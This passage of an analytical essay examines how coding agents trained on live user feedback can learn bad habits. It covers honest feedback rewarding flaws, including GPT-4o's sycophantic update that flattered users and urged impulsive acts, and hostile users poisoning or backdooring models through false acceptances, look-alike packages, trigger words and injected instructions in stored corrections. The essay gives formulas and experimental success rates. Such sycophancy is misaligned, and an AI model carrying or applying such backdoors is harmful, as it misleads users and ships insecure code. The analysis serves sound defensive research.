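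The argument fails for faults that users do not see. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a page where customers can download their invoices. The agent writes a page that works but never checks that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it, so any customer can read another's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The programmer tests the page with one account, finds that it works, and keeps the code. The session is a success by both quality measures Cursor reported for Composer 1.5, because the edit persisted and no dissatisfied message followed. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, whereas somebody may discover the flaw only a year later.

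If code without the check is also quicker to write or less likely to fail on the first try, the reward will favour leaving the check out, and honest users would then teach the model the same habit an attacker might want.

Cursor expects its agents to work for longer periods, with users reacting to a complete result every few hours or less often, instead of to a single edit. The company thinks this feedback will be rarer but clearer. Users may well test a finished product more thoroughly. But each judgement will cover much more code, and approving the result rewards every step that led to it, including any bad ones. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that longer sessions make it harder to work out which steps deserve credit.

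### When users liked the fault

Users sometimes reward a behaviour they have noticed even though it serves them badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

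OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

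Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction. An A/B test cannot catch this kind of fault if it measures the same approval that the new reward encourages.

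OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. This quick response gives Cursor's argument some support, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the fault could appear in almost any personal conversation. Far fewer people could have noticed a fault that appeared only in code using one company's library.

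OpenAI was releasing major updates to GPT-4o every few months, so it had one obvious earlier version to restore. A five-hour cycle like Composer's would produce about two dozen checkpoints in the five days or so between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, and a gradual change might have no obvious starting point. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the thumbs data from the other changes. User feedback very likely contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

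### Noise and bias in honest feedback

An agent's users mostly respond in ordinary language, which is more ambiguous than a button press. Software has to decide whether "now add a legend to the chart" is a complaint about the last answer or just the next request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this problem in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, using two public collections of conversations. One came from people who shared their logs in exchange for free use of a chatbot, and the other from a site where visitors compare anonymous models.

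The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common, making up more than half of the messages late in a conversation, but most of it was negative. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to find the feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had identified. A stronger model would probably do better now, but people disagree about these labels too. Two researchers labelling independently reached substantial but far from perfect agreement.

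Training that simply promotes praised responses would also promote some harmful ones, even when the praise is correctly identified. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests that it might have refused. On the comparison site, some users were trying to get the model to ignore its safety training (*jailbreak* it) and praised it to encourage further harmful answers.

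Liu and colleagues also trained two models with seven billion parameters on raw approval and disapproval, using KTO. Vicuna's score on a set of short questions stayed at 6.09 with one source of feedback and rose to 6.15 with the other. On harder questions taken from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source. Mistral, which started with much lower scores, improved on both tests, although with one source of feedback the gain on the harder test was tiny. These were small chat models trained on stored conversations, so the numbers do not apply to Composer. Cursor also has information that a chat log lacks, such as whether the user kept the code.

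Cursor finds its live feedback noisy and uses large batches to compensate. This works for random errors. If some users send an irritated message because they are tired, and others forget to complain, the errors tend to cancel, and a batch four times as large halves what remains. But if users on average have a consistent preference for flattery or code that hides its errors, a larger batch only measures that preference more precisely. Larger batches don't cancel an attacker's false feedback either, because it pushes the reward in the same direction every time.

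### Who still trains this way

The last clear public confirmation that Cursor trains on live sessions dates from spring 2026. Cassano said at the time that the company was releasing new versions every few hours and trying to shorten the cycle, though he expected to lengthen it again as agents took on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Such a version would learn from far fewer people, so each would have more influence on it.

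*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a later article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, attributes the gains of Composer 2.5, released in May, to simulated training with written hints and 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In his talk for AI Engineer that summer, Robinson said that users' ratings and comments helped Cursor identify weaknesses, which its staff then turned into tests and training tasks for future models. This gives people time to examine the feedback before it affects any weights. Robinson did not mention the five-hour cycle.

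Cursor's work then merged with that of its new owner. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that the July model became available in all Cursor plans. Musk wrote that a Grok foundation model's supplementary training included a lot of data from Cursor, but he did not specify whether this meant code, whole sessions or users' reactions. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on curated and model-generated data, followed by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, and does not mention live users. In November, Grok 4.8 was going through reinforcement learning before a limited release, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), but Musk did not say in his update where its rewards came from.

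These omissions are weak evidence that the practice has stopped. Live training starts after a model's release, so there is little reason to discuss it in a release announcement. The renaming of Cursor as Grok Build doesn't show whether the practice continues either. Engadget's report on the change describes a faster interface and a wider choice of models, including some from Anthropic and Google. SpaceX cannot retrain those companies' models on its users' reactions, so it could use live training in Grok Build only on models whose weights it controls. As of December 2026, it is not publicly known whether SpaceX trains any of them this way.

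Less information is available about other products. The material GitHub and Zed have published about their training covers models that suggest edits, and it doesn't explain how other companies train their coding agents.

### Training an agent by talking to it

Live training no longer requires a company of Cursor's size. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) released open software that trains an agent from its conversations. They tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The user's next message serves as feedback on the agent's last response. A separate model reads both and scores the response +1, −1 or 0.

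The software can also learn from the content of a correction. If the user writes that the agent should have checked a file first, the judging model condenses this into a short hint. The software adds the hint to the original context and calculates how probable each token would have been with it. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those values, so that next time it behaves as though the user had already corrected it. Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, but in simulation, with hints from its own training process.

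Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users played by language models. A student wanted homework answers without the bold text and numbered lists that might suggest AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The users never stated these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy the user in three consecutive sessions. The average was 10.3 when all three users shared one model with four billion parameters, 14.1 with the scores alone, and 15.0 when each user trained a separate model with both kinds of feedback.

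The agent learned this quickly partly because it updated its weights after every 16 samples. Each of Composer's updates draws on billions of tokens, so a single user has far less influence there. Corrections also give a user more control than pressing Tab does, since they specify what the model should have done. However, at each point in a response the hint adjusts only the four tokens to which the model already gave the highest probability, and the software caps the size of the adjustment. A correction therefore mostly strengthens options that were already likely.

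Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns from them directly, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data. Their simulated users were all sincere, so the experiments measure how fast the agent learns from honest feedback but don't show how far a dishonest user could steer it.

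## What a hostile user can and cannot make the model learn

Honest users can teach a model bad habits by accident, and a hostile user would try to do so on purpose with the same controls. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who prompts a chatbot and then approves or disapproves of its answer, but does not write the answer.

### What the attacker controls

In a code editor, the context takes the place of the prompt. An attacker can write any file, put the cursor anywhere and make any edits before the suggestion appears. They can then accept or reject it, change the code, and repeat the process from as many accounts as they can open. They cannot rewrite the model's output before the company records it, alter other people's reactions, or read the weights. They also have to guess how the reward is calculated, since companies rarely publish the full formula.

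*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024), short for feedback data injection, applies a similar threat model to code assistants. The attacker opens accounts that agree to share data, takes unfinished code from public repositories, and uses scripts to request suggestions and react to them. This attacker can choose the product, query each new version to see whether the attack is working, and adjust, whereas someone who plants bad code in public projects has to wait for a company to collect it. On a two-hour cycle like Tab's, the feedback attacker could check and adjust a dozen times a day.

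What a hostile user can teach the model depends largely on how the company uses corrections. Sun and colleagues describe systems that train on the code after the user has revised it. An attacker can then put bad code in the revision for the model to imitate, which amounts to data poisoning. Some systems restrict such feedback. Jigsaw, a research system, ignores it when the user has changed the suggestion too much. The code models PanGu-Coder and CodeFuse discard code with syntax errors, but insecure code usually has valid syntax.

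Cursor's published method for Tab uses only acceptances and rejections, so an attacker can only accept or reject what the model suggests. This restriction holds only if the company's servers keep their own record of each suggestion. Otherwise, a tampered editor could report that the user accepted code the model never wrote.

### What the attacker might want

A competitor might want to make the model worse. Rejecting every good suggestion would lower the model's reward and lead it to make fewer suggestions, but the competitor would have to do this across many languages and tasks, and the company would probably notice the falling accept rate.

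A hostile user may have the narrower aim of promoting a product. The maker of a payment service, for example, could accept every suggestion that uses its own library and reject those that use a rival's. The promoted code works, so honest users have little reason to reject it, and the company training the model would struggle to distinguish the campaign from real popularity.

An attacker could also teach the model an insecure habit, such as disabling certificate checks. This makes many programs easier to attack, but the attacker still has to find and exploit one. A look-alike package gives more direct control. Programmers install shared code by name, so the attacker publishes malicious code under a name similar to a popular package's, and anyone who accepts the suggestion and installs the package may run it. In their tests, Sun and colleagues tried to produce outputs including insecure code,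 advertisements and malicious libraries.

Any of these can become a backdoor if the attacker ties it to a trigger. The attack then reaches fewer programmers, but the attacker has less honest feedback to outweigh.

### How much false feedback it takes

Suppose honest users accept a bad suggestion with probability p. The attacker supplies a share f of the feedback in that kind of context and always accepts it. The accept rate in the combined feedback is then

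f + (1 − f)p.

With the example reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give for Tab, showing a suggestion earns more than silence when its accept rate exceeds 25%. The bad suggestion passes that threshold when

f > (0.25 − p) / (1 − p).

For p = 5%, f must exceed about 21%. Out of 1,000 reactions, 211 false acceptances and about 39 honest ones make up the 250 needed.

| Honest users' accept rate | Attacker's share needed | False acceptances per 100 honest reactions |
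|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 33 |
| 5% | 21% | 27 |
| 15% | 12% | 13 |
| 20% | 6% | 7 |
| 25% or more | none | none |

These figures, like the 25% threshold, are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on honest users. If a quarter of them accept an insecure line because they don't see the problem, the line passes the threshold without an attacker.

The share f applies to only one kind of context, so the attack can be much smaller than 21% suggests. If code that uses a certain library receives one in every 100,000 of the product's reactions, the attacker needs fewer than three false acceptances for every million reactions overall. But honest feedback on similar code also affects the suggestion, so the attacker may have to outweigh more than that library's users.

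The bad suggestion may also have to compete with a good one. Suppose honest users accept the safe alternative with probability s, and the attacker always rejects it. The safe suggestion's accept rate falls to (1 − f)s, and the bad suggestion overtakes it when

f > (s − p) / (1 + s − p).

If honest users accept the safe version 40% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, the attacker needs about 26% of the feedback, compared with the 21% needed to beat silence. If honest users accept both versions equally often, however, the formula gives zero, and even a small amount of false feedback can make the model prefer the bad version. Honest users could well accept both equally often in the case of `verify=False)`, since the program runs either way.

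### Why rare suggestions are hard to reinforce

An attacker cannot accept a suggestion that the model never makes, and accepting one that it rarely makes has little effect on training.

Suppose the model always offers one of two suggestions, the bad one with probability q, and a single number controls q through the function σ. The gradient of the average reward with respect to that number is

q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₂),

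where R₁ is the average reward for the bad suggestion and R₂ is the average for the safe one. An attacker who accepts every bad suggestion, for +0.75, and rejects every safe one, for −0.25, makes the difference between them exactly 1. If q is 0.5, the attacker's reactions to 1,000 suggestions add up to a push of 250. If q is 0.001, the bad suggestion appears about once in those 1,000 requests, and the push is about 1. The same effort therefore has about 250 times as much effect when the two suggestions are equally likely.

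The push grows as the bad suggestion becomes more common, so progress is slowest at the start. With small updates and a constant number of requests, this formula implies that a suggestion starting at 0.1% takes about 18 times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 2%. When starting from 0.1%, about nine tenths of that time is spent reaching 1%. Real training software often rescales gradients, so the exact numbers would differ.

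Long suggestions are especially unlikely to be sampled, because the probability of a suggestion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A sequence of ten tokens, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of only about 0.1%. An attacker is therefore more likely to succeed with aims that need only a small departure from ordinary code. Disabling a certificate check takes a few tokens, and models have seen many examples of it. A model is much less likely to generate, unprompted, a package name that the attacker has just invented.

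A hostile user can reward only code that the model suggests, but rewarding one insecure line can also raise the probability of related lines that the model has not yet suggested.

### From the attacker's files to everyone else's

The attacker can get around much of this limit by choosing contexts in which the bad output is already likely. Hillel and colleagues look for prompts that resemble the attacker's target prompt, so that what the model learns carries over to it. The prompts should also make the bad answer reasonably likely, so that the attacker has something to approve, but not certain, because the gradient in the formula above vanishes at q = 1 as well as at q = 0.

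The attacker prompts the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then rewards it for giving the false one. The random choice is meant to bring the probability of each answer close to one half, where the gradient is largest. The prompt also includes the question that other users might ask, which encourages the model to associate the false answer with that question and not only with the instruction to choose at random.

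A code-completion model tends to continue patterns in the surrounding code. If a programmer has disabled certificate checks throughout a file, the model is more likely to suggest disabling them again, and an attacker can write such a file on purpose.

This also gives the attacker a larger share of the reactions to the bad suggestion. Suppose honest users make 5,000 ordinary requests and see it in 1% of them, while the attacker makes 100 requests in prepared files and sees it in half of them. Each side reacts to the suggestion 50 times, so the attacker supplies half the feedback on it with about 2% of the requests.

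The model may learn a narrower lesson than the attacker wants. If it learns to disable checks in files that already disable them, this mostly strengthens an existing habit, and programmers with ordinary files will see no difference. A context that differs more from ordinary code may make the bad output easier to obtain, but it also makes the lesson less likely to carry over to ordinary code. Hillel and colleagues found that, in a language model with seven billion parameters, lessons can carry over to ordinary questions.

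This problem is worst for a look-alike package. The attacker can get the model to suggest an unfamiliar name by putting it in the file for the model to copy, but the victim's file won't contain it, so the model has to learn the name itself as well as a preference for it. A backdoor reduces the problem because the trigger appears in both the attacker's files and the victim's.

### Cheap attacks in theory

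Researchers have studied false rewards for years in a simpler setting, the *multi-armed bandit*. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, or "arms", and receives a noisy reward for it. A good algorithm soon settles on the best option and tries the others only occasionally. The number of these tries grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds add only a fixed number of tries.

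*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker sees each choice the learner makes and can change the reward before the learner receives it. It leaves the rewards for a target option unchanged and lowers the reward whenever the learner picks anything else. The target soon has the highest estimated reward, so the learner chooses it almost every time. The attacker then has to act only when the learner occasionally tries another option, so the total change in rewards also grows only logarithmically.

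In one simulation with two options, the learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. Raising the target option's reward instead of lowering the other option's takes much more manipulation, because the attacker has to change the reward every time the learner chooses the target, which is nearly every round if the attack works.

Jun and colleagues designed their attacks for two particular algorithms. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, give an attack that works against any algorithm with the usual logarithmic performance guarantee, even if the attacker doesn't know which one the learner uses. The attacker watches the learner to estimate the true rewards, and lowers the rewards of competing options just enough. To do this, the attacker must see each choice before changing its reward. Liu and Shroff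 contrast this with earlier work in which the attacker had to commit to changes for every option before the learner chose, a kind of attack that some algorithms can withstand.

They also consider a learner that updates in batches, which is closer to Cursor's practice. Between updates, the attacker edits the log of rewards. In 1,000 simulated trials with five options and 1,000 logged rounds each, the attack always succeeded. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% of the original rewards for one popular algorithm, less than 5% for another and less than 2% for a third. An ordinary user can only add entries to a company's feedback log, but this attack would be alarming if an outsider could edit existing ones.

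### Problems that resist false rewards

Some tasks are much harder to poison than others, even when the attacker can change every reward. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for linear Markov decision processes. These tasks have several steps, and each action in each situation has a list of numerical features. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, and the probabilities of what happens next are also linear in them.

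The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy. The test searches for a false reward function that meets three conditions:

- In every situation that the target policy reaches, the target action is better than every alternative by at least some margin ε, taking later rewards into account.
- The false function gives the same reward as the true one for every target action, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner complies.
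- The weights in the false function stay within a fixed size limit.

If the largest possible ε is positive, the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, the tampering required grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no special protection.

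In some tasks, an attacker cannot make the model prefer a target action. For example, suppose a task has one step, and the target action's features lie exactly halfway between those of two other actions. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the target's reward always equals the average of the other two. It can therefore never be higher than both, whatever false rewards the attacker chooses. If every action had its own separate feature, the attacker could lower the competing rewards one by one.

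Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the result on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. The learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases where their test predicted a successful attack, depending on the task, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases where the test predicted resistance. The test could give different predictions for two approximations of the same task, so its predictions depend on the learner's representation as well as the task.

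A large code model isn't a linear process, so this test cannot certify that one is safe. But the result gives some reason to expect that attacks will be easier for some suggestions than for others. If a model represents two suggestions in nearly the same way, it will be hard to train it to favor one and avoid the other. A distinctive library name makes the attacker's target easier for the model to separate from everything else.

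### An attack on preference learning and a defence

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the learner receives people's preferences instead of rewards. The learner tries a sequence of actions and asks m times whether people prefer it to a fixed reference sequence. It estimates a reward from the average answer and passes that estimate to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

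The attacker intercepts the answers. If a sequence follows the target policy, the attacker leaves them unchanged. Otherwise the attacker replaces them with answers that people would give if the sequence were worth nothing. The proof has four steps:

- The target policy is the best policy under the false preferences.
- With high probability, the algorithm learns a policy whose value under those preferences is within ε of the best.
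- The learned policy differs from the target by at most ε/H, where H is the number of steps in a sequence and the difference is measured over the probabilities of whole sequences.
- The number of changed answers is at most m times the number of sequences that the algorithm needs to learn.

The bound of ε/H seems to hold only if the target policy earns the maximum possible reward. If the target earns only a fifth of the maximum, a policy can deviate from it five times as often and still come within ε of the target's value.

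The bound on the attacker's effort is also weak. Apart from factors that depend on the length of the sequences, it is of the same order as the total number of answers the learner requests, so the theorem alone would allow an attack that changes nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence from a simulation. An agent on an 11-by-11 grid earned an average of 0.8 for moving right and 0.2 for moving down. Under attack it learned to move down, and the number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of sequences.

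The defence assumes that the attacker can change at most C of the m answers about any sequence, and that the learner is given the value of C. The learner collects enough answers that C is a small share of them. It also moves each average answer upward by a fraction C/(C + m) of its distance from 1, which makes it more likely to keep exploring actions that the attacker may have made look bad. With high probability, it then learns a nearly optimal policy under the true preferences. In the simulation, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same rate as the original agent without an attack.

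The guarantee covers very little tampering, however. With the values used in the simulation, the formula for m requires about eight trillion answers per sequence, of which the attacker may change about one in 1.6 million. Such proofs often require far more data than an algorithm needs in practice, so the defence may tolerate more tampering than this. But the theorem does not cover an attacker who supplies anything like 21% of the feedback. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that no algorithm can recover the true preferences if the attacker can change an unlimited number of answers.

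### When the attacker can only add feedback

The attackers in all these theoretical studies can intercept feedback before it reaches the learner. Someone who had broken into a company's systems might be able to do that, but an ordinary user cannot, so honest reactions continue to reach the model alongside the false ones.

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He et al., 2025) studies an attacker with roughly this limitation. The attacker can add fake ratings within the normal range but cannot change real ones. In one experiment, a learner recommended one of ten films, and the attacker tried to promote the least popular. By adding low ratings for the other nine at the right moments, the attacker made the learner choose the target film in 99.68% of a million rounds. When the same number of fake ratings were added at random times, the learner chose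 it in 0.02% of rounds.

The attack requires little tampering because the learner stops recommending films with low ratings, so it collects few honest ratings that could correct the mistake. Zeng and colleagues note that the amount of tampering required may grow in proportion to the number of rounds if honest feedback on those films keeps arriving anyway.

Tab differs from the film recommender in ways that mostly favour the company. Tab users can react only to what the model suggests, whereas a fake reviewer can rate any film. The recommender also averages all the ratings it has received, so an early burst of false ones keeps its influence. Each Tab update uses recent reactions, and older ones matter only through the changes they have already made to the weights.

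Tab can also show no suggestion, which earns a fixed reward of 0 that no user can lower. An attacker who rejects all the safe suggestions can make the model show fewer suggestions, but this doesn't make a bad suggestion worth showing if honest users accept it only 5% of the time. The attacker has to raise the bad suggestion's accept rate, which is the strategy that takes more manipulation in Jun and colleagues' analysis. In the earlier example, this takes about 27 false acceptances for every 100 honest reactions, for as long as the attack lasts. If the attack succeeds in raising the bad suggestion from 2% of requests to 50%, honest users see it 25 times as often, and the attacker has to add 25 times as many false acceptances to maintain its accept rate.

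Theory about stored preference data also suggests that an attacker would have to add a lot of feedback. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. The proof applies to an attacker who wants to control the whole policy. An attacker who wants to change one suggestion in a rare context has to outweigh only the honest feedback that affects that suggestion.

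The defence of Yang and colleagues is poorly suited to such an attacker because it assumes that honest people supply most of the answers about every sequence. In the attacker's own files, every reaction comes from the attacker, and the company can outweigh them only by combining them with other people's reactions in similar code. The company then has to decide which contexts are similar enough, but a backdoor attacker's files differ from other people's in the trigger, which is the feature the backdoor depends on.

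## Experiments that poisoned models through user feedback

Researchers have to use language models, rather than simulated bandits or grid worlds, to test how far behaviour learned from an attacker's own files carries over to other people's code, because that depends on how a language model generalises. Two studies have done this with feedback that an ordinary user could give. Sun and colleagues let the attacker correct the model's code, while Hillel and colleagues let the attacker only vote on the model's answers.

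### Earlier attacks on stored preferences

The first attacks on preference training assumed more access than a user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr tampered with the human preferences that train a reward model. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the resulting language model took harmful actions when its input contained a particular word. *RLHFPoison* describes how to choose which stored preferences to reverse so that a model learns to write longer answers, which take more computation to generate. The model's safety behaviour stayed intact, and in one version the answers grew longer only when the question contained a trigger word. Hillel and colleagues point out that attackers in studies of poisoned preferences typically control both the prompt and the response, whereas a chatbot user writes only the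 prompt.

### Correcting the model's code

Sun and colleagues ruled out attacking a commercial assistant on ethical grounds, and open-source assistants did not learn from feedback, so they built their own system. They started with Fauxpilot, an open-source completion system, and the Python version of CodeGen, a Salesforce code model with 350 million parameters. They then added *continual learning*, in which a model trains on one batch of data after another.

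A model that trains this way tends to forget what it learned from earlier batches. The researchers used REPEAT, a method that mixes representative old examples into each new batch and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier knowledge. It also discards examples that look like noise.

Companies rarely publish their users' feedback, so the researchers simulated it with 394,471 Python functions from public projects. They cut each function at a random point, treating the first part as a user's unfinished code and the second as the completion after the user had corrected it. To imitate feedback that arrives over time, they divided the functions into five equal batches and trained the model on each batch five times before moving to the next.

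The attacker's examples had the same form, but with a trigger in the unfinished code and bad code in the correction. The researchers first used harmless random text to find out which corrections the system would keep. It discarded invalid Python, but it allowed comments and changes of up to 100 characters, the most they tried. They then designed three backdoors within those limits:

- A comment about setting up an encrypted connection triggered code that used SSLv3, an obsolete and insecure version of the encryption protocol.
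- Code that imported a popular plotting library triggered a comment advertising a different one.
- Code that checked for a popular machine-learning library triggered a command to install a package with a nearly identical name.

In the first experiment, only the last of the five batches contained poisoned examples. To measure the attack success rate, the researchers added the trigger to the end of 22,176 pieces of unfinished code that the model had not seen, and counted the completions that contained the bad code. Nine poisoned examples among 85,082 gave success rates of 68.6% for the obsolete protocol, 20.5% for the advertisement and 28.7% for the look-alike package. With 0.1% of the examples poisoned, or about 85, all three success rates were between 94% and 95%, and with 1% poisoned they exceeded 99%. The model never produced the bad code in these tests when it was trained without poisoned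 examples.

So few examples were enough partly because each one contained the exact code the attacker wanted. The result is therefore a serious warning for products that train on corrected code, but it is much less relevant to Tab, where an attacker can reward only what the model has already suggested.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The trigger always came immediately before where the model had to continue, whereas in a real file it might be hundreds of lines higher. Every test prompt contained the trigger, so the success rates do not measure how often the model produced the bad code without it.

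### How long the backdoors lasted

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues poisoned the first batch and then continued training on clean ones. In another version, they poisoned the fifth batch as well.

| Backdoor | Poisoning rate | After the poisoned batch | After one clean batch | After four clean batches | After three clean batches and a second poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete protocol | 0.01% | 79.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 67.1% |
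| Obsolete protocol | 0.1% | 98.7% | 78.3% | 2.9% | 96.5% |
| Obsolete protocol | 1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Advertisement | 0.01% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| Advertisement | 0.1% | 90.8% | 41.0% | 0.3% | 94.9% |
| Advertisement | 1% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 31.0% | 99.0% |
| Look-alike package | 0.01% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Look-alike package | 0.1% | 98.9% | 72.1% | 0.1% | 75.7% |
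| Look-alike package | 1% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 91.8% | 99.8% |

At the two lower poisoning rates, four clean batches almost completely removed all three backdoors. At 1%, two of the three still worked more than 90% of the time, which contradicts Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a backdoor cannot persist under continual learning. REPEAT may have helped to preserve them, because the old examples it replays could include poisoned ones. A model trained without replay might lose a backdoor sooner, but it would also lose more of what it had learned from honest users.

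The advertisement faded fastest at the 1% rate. This may be because importing a plotting library is common in ordinary Python, so the clean batches may have contained counterexamples.

Poisoning the fifth batch brought every backdoor back, but the first injection doesn't seem to have made the second any easier. With about nine examples, the success rates returned to 67.1%, 18.8% and 21.0%, slightly below those in the first experiment, where the model had no earlier exposure. An attacker who could supply only a few examples per batch would therefore have to keep supplying them.

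These results measure fading by the amount of clean data, so they don't show how many hours or days fading would take in a real product. Each clean batch held roughly 80,000 examples, and the model trained on it five times.

### Three detectors that missed the poison

Sun and colleagues then tested whether existing tools could find the poisoned examples. They used a poisoning rate of 1%, which should have been easier to detect than the lower rates. They tried the tools on two of the backdoors and on two versions of a different attack described below.

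*Activation clustering* sorts examples into two groups according to the model's internal representations of them, to try to group the poisoned ones together. It flagged 43.7% of the examples that carried the obsolete-protocol backdoor and 45.1% of the clean examples, so it worked no better than deleting examples at random. If a company deleted everything the tool flagged in a batch of 85,000, it would lose about 38,000 clean examples, and about 1% of the remainder would still be poisoned.

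*Spectral signatures* is a method for detecting examples whose internal representations are unusual. It flagged between 2.3% and 3.2% of the poisoned data and 2.2% of the clean data, so it too was hardly better than chance.

The third tool, ONION, flags individual tokens that a language model rates as unlikely in context, because inserted text often doesn't fit its surroundings. It had the best result of the three, catching 55.0% of the tokens inserted for the advertisement, but it also flagged about 46% of ordinary tokens, and only 0.1% of the tokens it flagged were malicious. Against the other attack, it caught about a fifth of the inserted tokens at the same false alarm rate, so it flagged the attacker's text less often than ordinary code. Code is full of names and constants that are hard to predict, which may be why this method works so poorly.

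The poisoned examples had also passed the system's routine checks on line length, duplicates and syntax. These tools and checks all look for unusual code, but each poisoned example was ordinary code with one short, plausible addition. Sun and colleagues did not test any detector built specifically for feedback, such as one that compares the behaviour of different accounts.

### Feedback that works without training

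The other attack works without changing the model's weights. Jigsaw, which writes code for a Python data-analysis library, stores users' corrected code and includes the four most relevant examples in the prompt for each new request. Sun and colleagues rebuilt it around OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and submitted corrections with malicious instructions or messages in the comments. The system stored 88 of their 94 corrections. It then retrieved at least one malicious example for 52% or 64% of 340 test requests from other users, depending on the search method.

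The model usually ignored what it found, and between 0.6% and 8.8% of requests produced the result the attacker wanted. Success depended heavily on the kind of comment. The model copied a web link or contact message 95% to 97% of the time when all four examples contained the same one, but followed an instruction addressed to it less than 1% of the time when all four contained one. A single example with an instruction worked in 5% to 16% of requests. This attack works as soon as the system stores the correction, but a company can undo it without retraining by deleting the stored examples.

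### Voting on the model's answers

In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can only vote on the model's answers, which is much closer to a Tab user's position. They first measured how often a model gives the bad answer when a prompt asks it to choose at random. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model of the same size used for the main results, gave it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. At these rates, the attacker has plenty of bad answers to reward.

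The training set for the main experiments had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of preferences about chatbot answers and represented ordinary users. Training with KTO took less than an hour on one processor because the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A script assembled the attacker's examples from prepared prompts and answers and assigned the votes by rule, so none of these votes came from a live system.

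The simplest test concerned an invented animal called a wag. The model had to choose between a statement that described wags as real and one that denied they were. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?". Random guessing would give about 50%, so the 51% suggests that the votes stopped the model from rejecting the claim but did little to make it favor the claim. The 65% is better evidence that it learned the claim. An attacker who could write the training examples directly raised the figure to 97%.

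False financial news was easier to spread. The researchers tried to teach the model headlines such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it chose the false headline 73% of the time. Success depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

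The ratio of 1 to 100 makes that last result look more alarming than it is. Hillel and colleagues think the clean examples failed to cancel the attack because they concerned other subjects and pushed the weights in unrelated directions. If so, the attacker's share f of the feedback about the false headlines was close to 1, even though the poisoning rate was only 1%. The experiment did not include thousands of honest users voting against the same headlines. In a code editor, the closest equivalent would be an attack on a library that almost nobody else uses.

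### Insecure code from votes alone

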